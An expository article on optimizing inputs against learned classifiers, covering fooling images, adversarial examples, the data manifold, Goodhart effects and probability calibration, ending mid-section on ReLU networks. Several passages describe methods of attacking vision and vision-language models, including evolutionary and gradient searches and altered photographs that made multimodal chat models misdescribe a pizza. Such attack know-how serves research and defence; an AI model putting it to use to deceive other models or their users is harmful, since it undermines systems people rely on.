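# Optimizing outputs against a learned classifier, and how the results drift away from real data

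## Scores, probabilities and the data a classifier has seen

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, handwritten marks into the digits 0 to 9, or loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay. Normally a person supplies the input and the program returns the class. When optimizing an output against a classifier, a person instead chooses the class, and a search procedure looks for the input that the classifier rates highest for it. Researchers do this to visualize what a trained program responds to, and developers of image generators use a related method, guidance, to steer a picture towards a chosen subject. The highest-rated input may resemble nothing in the class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced what they called fooling images, which no person could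 recognize but which accurate classifiers assigned to a class with over 99% confidence.

How a search comes to end there depends on what the maximized number measures, and for which inputs it measures it.

### From a score to a probability

Training begins with examples whose classes people already know. The simplest classifier multiplies each part of the input by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the sums separate the classes. A deep neural network computes a far more complicated function, with millions of weights or more, but it also produces one number per class. That number is the classifier score, or logit. It can be positive or negative, with no limit on its size.

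A further step turns scores into class probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that one reads as the chance of a class given the input. With two classes a single score a is enough, and the conversion is the sigmoid function:

σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

With two classes, the sigmoid function converts a score of 0 to a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 to 0.88 and a score of 8 to 0.9997. With more classes, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged.

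The sigmoid can look like an arbitrary way of squashing a number into range. The textbook chapter *Linear Models for Classification* derives it from Bayes' rule instead. Write p(x|A) for the probability density of input x among members of class A, and p(A) for the share of A among all inputs. The probability of A given x is then exactly σ(a), provided that

a = ln [ p(x|A) p(A) / ( p(x|B) p(B) ) ]

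An ideal score is therefore the log odds of A against B. It depends on the ratio of two densities, which can be very large or very small even where both densities are tiny.

A trained network only approximates this ideal. Standard training picks the weights that maximize the probability of the training examples' known labels, and this criterion doesn't involve any other inputs. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is likewise defined relative to a specified distribution of inputs.

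### The gradient with respect to the input

Searching for a high-scoring image by trial and error would be slow, since even a small photograph contains over a hundred thousand numbers. The gradient makes the search faster by giving, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score would change if that number alone rose slightly. The search uses these rates to change the input while the weights stay fixed. Training does the reverse, using gradients with respect to the weights.

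*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) put the input gradient to two uses. One was to explain a classification: a single backward pass through the network yields a saliency map, which is brightest, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, at the pixels where a small change would most alter the class score. The other was to generate an image, by taking a small step in the direction of the gradient, recomputing it and stepping again. This is gradient ascent:

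new x = old x + step size × gradient of the score at x

With two classes, maximizing the score and maximizing the probability follow much the same path. *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining* (Neal, 2013) gives the slope of the sigmoid as σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which is always positive, so the gradient of the probability points the same way as the gradient of the score but is shorter. With many classes the directions can differ, because a softmax probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall.

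### Models of labels and models of inputs

Most image classifiers are discriminative models. They learn p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, but not p(x), how likely the input itself is. A generative model learns p(x) and can be sampled to produce new inputs. Generative models can also be used for classification, by fitting a separate density p(x|y) for each class and applying Bayes' rule.

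Statisticians have long compared discriminative and generative models as classifiers. Discriminative training usually involves fewer parameters, and it does better when the assumed shape of the class densities is wrong. Neal adds that an accurate generative model should do better because it has more information to work with. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with naive Bayes, a simple generative one. Logistic regression had lower error when data were plentiful, but naive Bayes could approach its own, higher error limit with much less data, so the better choice depended on the size of the training set.

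A discriminative model divides the whole space of possible inputs into classes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. Someone optimizing an input can then find one deep inside the region, far from any boundary, that gets a very high probability without resembling the examples. They proposed that a model of the joint density p(y, x) might be harder to fool, because it would also provide p(x), and users could discount a confident label when p(x) was low. In 2014 they could not test this on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, because generative models did not yet scale to images of that size.

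Such classifiers now exist, with mixed results. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports advantages over discriminative models on realistic tests where the data differ from the training set, though diffusion-based versions need what it describes as an impractical amount of computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found that generative classifiers beat standard ResNet networks on one set of difficult photographs, but its own classifier had no noticeable advantage on the other shifted datasets. A diffusion-based classifier did remarkably well on sketches, but two other generative classifiers did not, which suggests that the benefit came from how diffusion models train rather than from modelling p(x|y) itself. All of these tests used unusual images that had not been optimized against the classifier, so they are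 only indirect evidence about the 2014 proposal.

### The data manifold

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) offers a thought experiment about where real images lie in the space of possible images. Choosing every pixel value at random would practically never produce an image that a person would accept as natural, however many times it was repeated. Yet a real photograph can be deformed slightly and still look natural. Real images are therefore extremely sparse in the space of possible images, but they join up smoothly with their neighbours, like a thin curved sheet in a large room. This thin region is called the data manifold, and an input outside it is off-manifold.

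The region seems to be very thin. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances from each ImageNet photograph to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent directions of variation the photographs have. Their estimates ranged from 26 to 43, while an ImageNet picture at the usual size consists of 150,528 numbers. To check the method, they applied it to artificial images from a generator with only ten inputs left free to vary, and the estimate settled near ten.

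That check does not show that the estimates are accurate in higher dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that estimators of this type underestimate the true dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The ImageNet figures are therefore best read as lower bounds. Even if 43 were too low by a factor of a hundred, the true dimension would still be under 3% of the number of pixel values.

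The claim that real data form a manifold is more doubtful than the claim that they occupy a thin region. In mathematics, a manifold has the same dimension everywhere and never branches, and Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, argue that most real data break both rules. They treat low dimension as a separate property; for example, three lines meeting in a Y are one-dimensional but not a manifold. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets are better described by a collection of disconnected pieces with different dimensions than by a single surface. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) adds that real images cluster near such a surface but do not lie exactly on it. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, note that the surface's curvature and similar properties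 can rarely be observed in realistic data.

The data manifold is thus an idealization. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that it is useful even if it is "slightly off". It works well enough for judging optimized images, as long as being "off-manifold" is treated as a matter of degree.

### Extremal Goodhart and three things to maximize

This kind of problem arises wherever people optimize a proxy for what they want. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a decision-maker who has a goal G but can only measure a proxy M, and who keeps the cases where M exceeds some threshold. Extremal Goodhart occurs when this selection reaches a region "where old relationships no longer hold" between M and G.

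"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes two causes of extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between a proxy and the goal breaks down at extreme values. In model insufficiency, the learned relationship is an approximation that is good enough only over the observed range. For example, a curve fitted without its higher-order terms goes wrong once those terms grow large. In a change of regime, the learned relationship may be exactly right over the observed range, but a different one holds beyond it. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, and even careful readings at low altitude would not reveal the second pattern. In the milder regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for lucky noise, but a higher proxy value still goes with a higher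 goal value on average.

A classifier's output is the proxy, and the goal is usually an input that a person would accept as a good member of the class. A search can maximize the score, maximize a probability, or stay within regions where a generative model puts real data. A case small enough to solve exactly shows how these three methods differ.

### Two classes on a line

Let each input be a single number x. Members of class A follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, members of class B follow one with mean −2 and variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. The equal shares cancel in the log odds, as do the constants in front of the two densities, which leaves

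a(x) = −(x − 2)²/2 + (x + 2)²/2 = [ (x² + 4x + 4) − (x² − 4x + 4) ] / 2 = 4x

The squared terms cancel too, because the variances are equal. The exact score is 4x, and the exact probability of A is σ(4x).

| x | Score | Probability of A | Density of A, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14 |
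| 10 | 40 | 1 − 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The score rises by 4 for every unit of x, without limit. Gradient ascent from 0 with a step size of 0.1 passes the centre of class A after five steps and reaches 10 after twenty-five. The probability always stays below 1, but it also keeps increasing with x, because its slope, 4σ(4x)(1 − σ(4x)), is positive everywhere. Ascent on the probability does slow down, since the slope at x = 2 is already only about 0.001, but this does not mean that the probability is higher for real data. A larger step size overcomes the slowdown, and the probability ranks candidates in the same order as the score.

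Up to x = 2, the centre of A, a higher score goes with a higher density of A. Beyond 2, the score keeps rising while the density falls. This does little harm at first, because half of A's members lie above 2 and an x of 3 is as ordinary as an x of 1. By x = 10, the density has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁴ of its peak, while the classifier's probability for A is higher than at the centre.

The densities are exact, so the probability contains no learning error and is perfectly calibrated for draws from this mixture of A and B. Only about three draws in 10¹⁶ would land above 10, but essentially all of them would come from A, because B's density there is smaller than A's by a factor of about 10¹⁷. A draw from the mixture at x = 10 therefore has probability 1 − 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of coming from A. An optimizer's output is not a draw from the mixture, since the search put x at 10 because the probability of A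 is high there. The classifier divides all the probability between A and B, so it cannot indicate that x came from neither.

The probability of A can also be high on B's side. Suppose A has variance 4 while B keeps variance 1. The squared terms no longer cancel, and the score becomes (3x² + 20x + 12)/8 − ln 2, which rises at both extremes of x. At x = −10, eight units beyond the centre of B on the side away from A, the exact probability of A is 0.999998. Neither class would plausibly produce this input, but A is the more likely source because its spread is wider.

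Including the density of the inputs changes where the search ends. In the original example, p(x) has two peaks of equal height, one of them in the middle of B, so p(x) alone is not enough. Multiplying it by the probability of A gives the joint density that Nguyen and colleagues had in mind. By Bayes' rule, this product equals half the density of A, and its maximum is at x = 2. That density is known in the example, but for photographs it has to be learned from a finite set of pictures, and the learned density can be wrong in places where there were no pictures.

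## What maximizing the raw score produces

In the example with two classes on a line, the search could only move left or right, and it passed the centre of class A on its way out. In an ImageNet picture, a search can change all 150,528 values at once. The result depends on where the search starts and how far it may go. A search that starts at a photograph and stays close to it can produce an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label. A long search that starts from noise or a blank image usually produces a fooling image.

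### A small step from a real image

Attempts to mislead classifiers are older than deep learning. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the research back to 2004, when attackers in academic studies got past spam filters by altering the text of an email. Those attackers could rewrite as much of the email as they liked. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked instead for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

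minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

They could only solve this approximately, but they found a suitable change for every image they tried on every network they studied, including AlexNet, an influential early deep network for ImageNet photographs. For AlexNet, an average distortion of 0.0065 was enough in a sample of 64 photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this is less than two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. In the examples they published, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

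Random changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than optimized ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Optimized distortions about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" of the input space that random sampling rarely hits.

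### The linear account

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which doesn't need pockets. Consider a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. Shift each input value by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then raises the score, and the total increase is

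ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The largest change to any single pixel remains ε however big the image is, but the change in the score grows with n.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, shifting each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, changes the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. In a two-class problem, that could move the score from −7 to 8 and the probability from 0.0009 to 0.9997. If the shifts had the same size but random signs, most of them would cancel, and with every weight exactly 0.01 in size, the score would typically change by only about 0.04. This is why noise that looks much worse to a person can leave the label unchanged.

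Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close to linear, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. They therefore used the gradient in place of the weights and took a single step. On handwritten digits, they shifted each pixel by 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. A simple linear classifier then misclassified 99.9% of the digits. A deep network misclassified 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A shift of 0.007 per value changed the label of an ImageNet photograph. When they varied the step size, the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that misclassified inputs lie in isolated pockets.

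*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more literally. Many networks divide the input space into regions and compute an exactly linear function inside each one. If the linear account were strictly true, a photograph and its adversarial version should share a region. The paper found that the path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. This refutes the strict version but is weaker evidence against the looser one, which needs only a roughly constant slope for the small shifts to add up. The slope can stay roughly constant across many boundaries if it changes only a little at each one.

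Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a generative model that classified digits with an error rate of 0.88%. The same kind of step raised its error rate to 97.5%, so modelling the inputs was not enough by itself to protect the labels. The experiment did not test the further proposal by Nguyen and colleagues that users could discount a label when the input is improbable.

### A long search from noise

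The linear account also predicts that almost any input far enough from the data will get a confident label, because a linear score becomes more extreme with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this without searching for high-scoring inputs. They gave a deep network trained on digits 10,000 samples of random noise, with values spread more widely than those of real pixels. The network gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. A linear classifier did so in 59.8% of cases, and a radial basis function network, whose output falls with distance from stored points, never did.

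Of the noise samples that fooled the digit network, 45.3% were classified as 5s and none as 8s, so noise alone can't be relied on to produce a chosen class. Nguyen and colleagues tried the harder task of finding a high-scoring image for every class. They used AlexNet for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a smaller network, LeNet, for the ten digits.

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's outputs and not its gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image for each class. It repeatedly copies one of these images, alters the copy at random and scores it with the classifier. If the copy scores higher than the current best image for any class, it replaces that image. An image that began as a candidate for one class can therefore become the starting point for another.

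Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two ways of describing an image. The direct encoding stores a value for every pixel. It starts from random noise and alters the values independently, so its images tend to look like television static. The patterned encoding uses a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. A single change to this network can affect the whole picture, and its components tend to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognize. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would produce recognizable pictures too.

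With direct encoding, LeNet classified the evolved images as digits with 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations, but the images still looked like static. The patterned encoding reached the same confidence with images that contained more strokes but were no easier to read.

ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, although the search reached at least 99% for 45 classes. With the patterned encoding, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real test photographs was 60.3%, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A rule that accepted only images above 88% would have accepted about half of the images evolved with the patterned encoding and rejected more than half of the real ones.

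Later evidence suggests that the low figure for direct encoding came from a short search, rather than from a large and varied training set protecting the classifier from static. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet in *SPOOF* and got a similar median, 25.89%. When they allowed about six times as many queries per class, the median rose to 99.91%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise. It produced images that reached 99.99% confidence but were mostly unrecognizable, and they looked different from the evolved ones.

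All these searches maximized the softmax probability rather than the raw score, which may explain why the patterned search did worst on dogs and cats. ImageNet contains many breeds, and a picture that scores highly as a Japanese spaniel is likely to score highly as a Blenheim spaniel too, which keeps both probabilities down. A search that maximized the raw score wouldn't have this problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggested another possible reason, which is that the network learned dogs and cats better because it had so many training pictures of them.

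### Repeated parts

The patterned images often make sense to a viewer who knows the label. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that a search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything its members share. This fits the definition of an ideal score as the log odds of one class against another. Red stitching is much more common in pictures of baseballs than in other pictures, so it raises the score a lot even if there is no ball.

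Many of the images also repeat the same element. The encoding favours repetition, so Nguyen and colleagues checked whether repetition also raised the classifier's confidence. When they removed some of the copies by hand, confidence fell slightly in many images. They took this as a sign that the networks learn small and medium-sized parts rather than the overall structure of an object. A person would be less inclined to see a fox in a picture with dozens of fox ears, but the training photographs include no such pictures, so training never penalises a high score for them.

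The evidence for this reading is only suggestive. The drop in confidence was small, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the elaborate structure came from the way the search builds images and isn't needed to fool a classifier. They took random noise and made one gradient step towards a chosen class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On average, 75.3% of attempts gave the chosen class a probability of at least 50%. The success of the longer direct search also supports their argument. A search can therefore reach a high score by producing distinctive parts, but it can also do so without producing anything a person would call a part.

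### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

High-scoring static may contain patterns that do predict the class, even though it looks like a malfunction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst small change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps on ordinary photographs, but an adversary can reverse it with a change nobody would notice. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so a network will use such features whenever the data contain them.

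To test whether the data contain patterns that classifiers use but people don't notice, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 picture slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the old network, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them.

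The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. With random labels, the network could have learned from visible features, because the alteration may also add a faint trace of those of the new class. In a stricter version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so the features people could see consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network trained on that version still got 43.7% right.

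In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features instead. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a network that withstands small changes. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network that was also fairly resistant to such changes, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

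These experiments show that some adversarial changes carry real information about the class, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples from which a network could learn nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that even the informative changes are not as good as ordinary features, because a network cannot learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

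An image optimized for the score can accumulate fragile features that were valid evidence of the class in photographs. The score then tracks something real about the class, but not what a person looks for.

### Rare errors in high dimensions

Another explanation is based on the shape of the space rather than the contents of the images. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial problem in which they knew exactly where the data lay. Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere it was on. After training on 50 million points, their network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

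They then searched for errors, moving only along the sphere where each search began. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were an average of 0.18 from the random starting point. By comparison, the two closest points in a random sample of 10,000 from that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were extremely rare but close to almost every point on the sphere. Because the search never left the sphere, the errors were on the data manifold, so adversarial examples do not have to be off-manifold. The network also confidently assigned some points to the inner sphere that were more than 2 units from the centre, well outside both spheres.

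Gilmer and colleagues proved that this combination is unavoidable for spheres. If a classifier is right on a proportion p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.1. Almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. Even a cap around the pole that covers just 1% of the surface has to reach nearly to the equator, and so comes near most other points.

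A simpler network in the same study was accurate for the wrong reasons. Its decision depended on 500 numbers, and it could be perfect only if each one lay within a certain range. After training on a million points, more than half of the numbers were outside their range, but the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. The resulting errors in its calculation cancelled out on a typical point, but a search can look for the rare points where they add up. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

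The theorem fits real images less well. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, though the geometry allowed for a far more resistant network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent account of deep learning theory, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

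The three explanations are compatible because they address somewhat different questions. The linear account explains how tiny changes add up to a large one, the feature account explains why some of those changes carry information about a class, and the spheres show that errors can be nearby even when the error rate is low. Only the linear account is of much use for explaining long searches from noise. It predicts high confidence far from the data, and a later theorem proves a precise version of that prediction for a common type of network.

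### Making the images recognizable

Researchers who used gradient ascent to study networks wanted pictures they could interpret, so they restricted the search. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* penalized large pixel values, and its pictures showed some recognizable pieces, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists the techniques other groups added over the next two years: blurring the image during the search, penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, shifting the image at random, and favouring small patches that resemble patches of real photographs.

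DeepDream, which Google released in 2015, used the same method to increase the overall activity of a layer in the middle of the network instead of the probability of a class. It usually started with a photograph and exaggerated whatever patterns the layer already responded to. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) notes how surprising it is that pictures made by such methods resemble animals, since the networks had learned only to tell animals apart, not to draw them.

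The restrictions work because they rule out most of the static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while unrestricted ascent tends to produce patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Blurring the image at every step removes those patterns, so the search has to raise the score through larger shapes, which people recognize more easily. The researcher supplies the knowledge of what photographs look like, so the resulting image comes only partly from the classifier.

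Restricting the optimization to produce clearer pictures can lower the classifier's confidence. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on pixel values to their gradient ascent, the average confidence fell slightly, to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures became clearer. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) objects that such penalties also remove genuine fine detail, including edges. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies on patterns people cannot see, a restriction that hides those patterns represents the network less faithfully.

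A newer restriction gets much better pictures. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimized images against CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Plain ascent on the pixels gave noise. Adding random shifts and averaging over several models gave some structure, but the images were still incoherent. They then built the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, each stretched to full size, and optimized all the layers together. This produced recognizable volcanoes and street scenes in 100 steps, without a generative model.

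Fort and Whitaker present this as a sign that classifiers and similar models contain a good deal of hidden knowledge about how things look. Their sample pictures support that, and have roughly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs. However, CLIP also gives high scores to images that spell out the caption in letters, so they had to add a term to discourage text.

### Whether newer models still accept fooling images

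Later networks classify photographs far more accurately than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. To see whether they are also harder to fool, Gupta and colleagues ran both of the 2014 evolutionary searches on ResNet-50, a more recent convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, an early vision transformer. They also ran SPOOF, a simpler search of their own that starts from a black image and keeps small random changes that raise the target class's probability. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same number of queries per class for each method.

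| Classifier | Patterned encoding | Direct encoding | SPOOF | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The transformer was the easiest to fool with static and with nearly black images, so greater accuracy on photographs had not made it more resistant. The mean confidence for SPOOF images was only about 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, so the medians hide some classes for which confidence stayed lower. On the transformer, the mean was above 99%. Retraining with fooling images as an extra class gave only partial protection.

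In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested the same weakness by starting with real photographs and searching for large changes that left the network's label unchanged. On CIFAR-10 the pictures turned into coloured noise, but the network still gave the correct label with almost 100% confidence. A second network, not used in the search, classified only 48.5% of them correctly. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy to about 15%, so the optimized changes were not unusually destructive, but they preserved the first network's answer while the object disappeared. Borji's direct evidence about people is thin, since his pilot study had only five participants.

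Models that connect images with language have similar weaknesses. Freiberger and Kun (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found single images that CLIP matched to many different captions. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes a method that raised CLIP's scores by an average of 27.3% while keeping the pictures presentable. Much of the gain depended on colour, since converting the altered pictures to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals.

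Chat models that accept images have also failed on altered photographs. In examples from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 described a subtly altered photograph of a pizza as chickens. These are adversarial examples rather than fooling images, and both models are now several generations old. The recent experiments with unrecognizable images used image classifiers and CLIP, so they don't show how often such images would fool the strongest multimodal models of late 2026.

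## Replacing the score with a calibrated probability

Classifiers gave many of the fooling images probabilities above 99%, but nobody would judge 99% of those images to be members of their class. Standard methods for calibrating probabilities work well on ordinary photographs. They help much less in a search for high-scoring inputs, partly because they usually don't change which input scores highest.

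### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal definition. For each input, the classifier returns a predicted class Ŷ and a confidence P̂, which is the probability it assigns to that class. It is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Y is the true class. Out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The outer probability refers to one particular joint distribution of inputs and labels.

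Nobody can check this condition exactly, because very few predictions share precisely the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the proportion of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

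ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other 400 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. If half of all pictures show cats, a program that always answers "cat" with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. An average can also hide a large error in one group. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested whether language models could recognize harmful text. One, Llama-3.1-8B, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones because it flagged nearly everything.

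### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, LeNet had an expected calibration error of 4.9% and a 110-layer ResNet had one of 16.5%. They suggested, but did not claim to have proved, that this happens because a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

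Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number T before the softmax. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The user picks the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels of held-out examples. This reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), temperature scaling is still the most widely deployed method of correcting a trained network's probabilities.

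With two classes, the corrected probability is σ(a/T), where a is the score and T is the temperature. At T = 2, the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73 for an input with a score of 2, and from 0.9997 to 0.98 for one with a score of 8. The second input still has the higher probability, because σ(a/T) rises with a for any positive T. The input that maximized the score therefore also maximizes the corrected probability. The same is true of Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one constant and adds another, as long as the multiplier is positive. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, can create ties but never reverses the order of two inputs.

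Hu observed this in language models that chose between flagging a text and letting it through. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it didn't change the decisions or the order of the confidences. Someone searching for the text that such a model rates safest would therefore find the same text with or without the correction.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-class example in which two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 before scaling, and 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. According to the paper, such reversals should affect very few inputs. They also offer little protection against a search, because an input whose target score is far enough above the scores for all other classes gets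 a probability near 1 at any fixed temperature.

### Many inputs tie near 1

One advantage of maximizing a probability instead of a raw score is that the search gains little by moving away from ordinary members of the class. In the earlier example with two classes on a line, moving from the centre of class A at x = 2 out to x = 10 raised the score from 8 to 40 but the probability by only 0.0003, because ordinary members of the class already have probabilities close to 1.

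Even a small penalty on x can then stop the search. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per unit of x. The score rises by 4 per unit, so a search that maximizes the score minus the penalty never stops. A search that maximizes the probability minus the penalty stops at about x = 2.07, where the slope of the probability falls to 0.001. If the classifier had been overconfident and needed a temperature of 2, the corrected probability would have levelled off later, and the search would have stopped at about x = 3.8. Correcting overconfidence can therefore weaken the benefit of saturation.

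Without a penalty, nothing keeps the search near the data. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many programs use, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17, a little beyond x = 4 in this example. All inputs further out get the same probability, so the result depends on how the search generates and selects its candidates. If it chooses among real photographs, the winner will be a real photograph. If it can change every pixel freely, most candidates with a probability near 1 are unlikely to look like anything, because natural images are a tiny part of the space of possible images. For example, the digit classifier LeNet gave a probability of 99.99% to static produced by an evolutionary search.

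### Why confidence rises along a ray

In the two-class example, certainty far from the data was correct because class A was the more likely source. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network becomes certain far from its training data, whatever that data is like.

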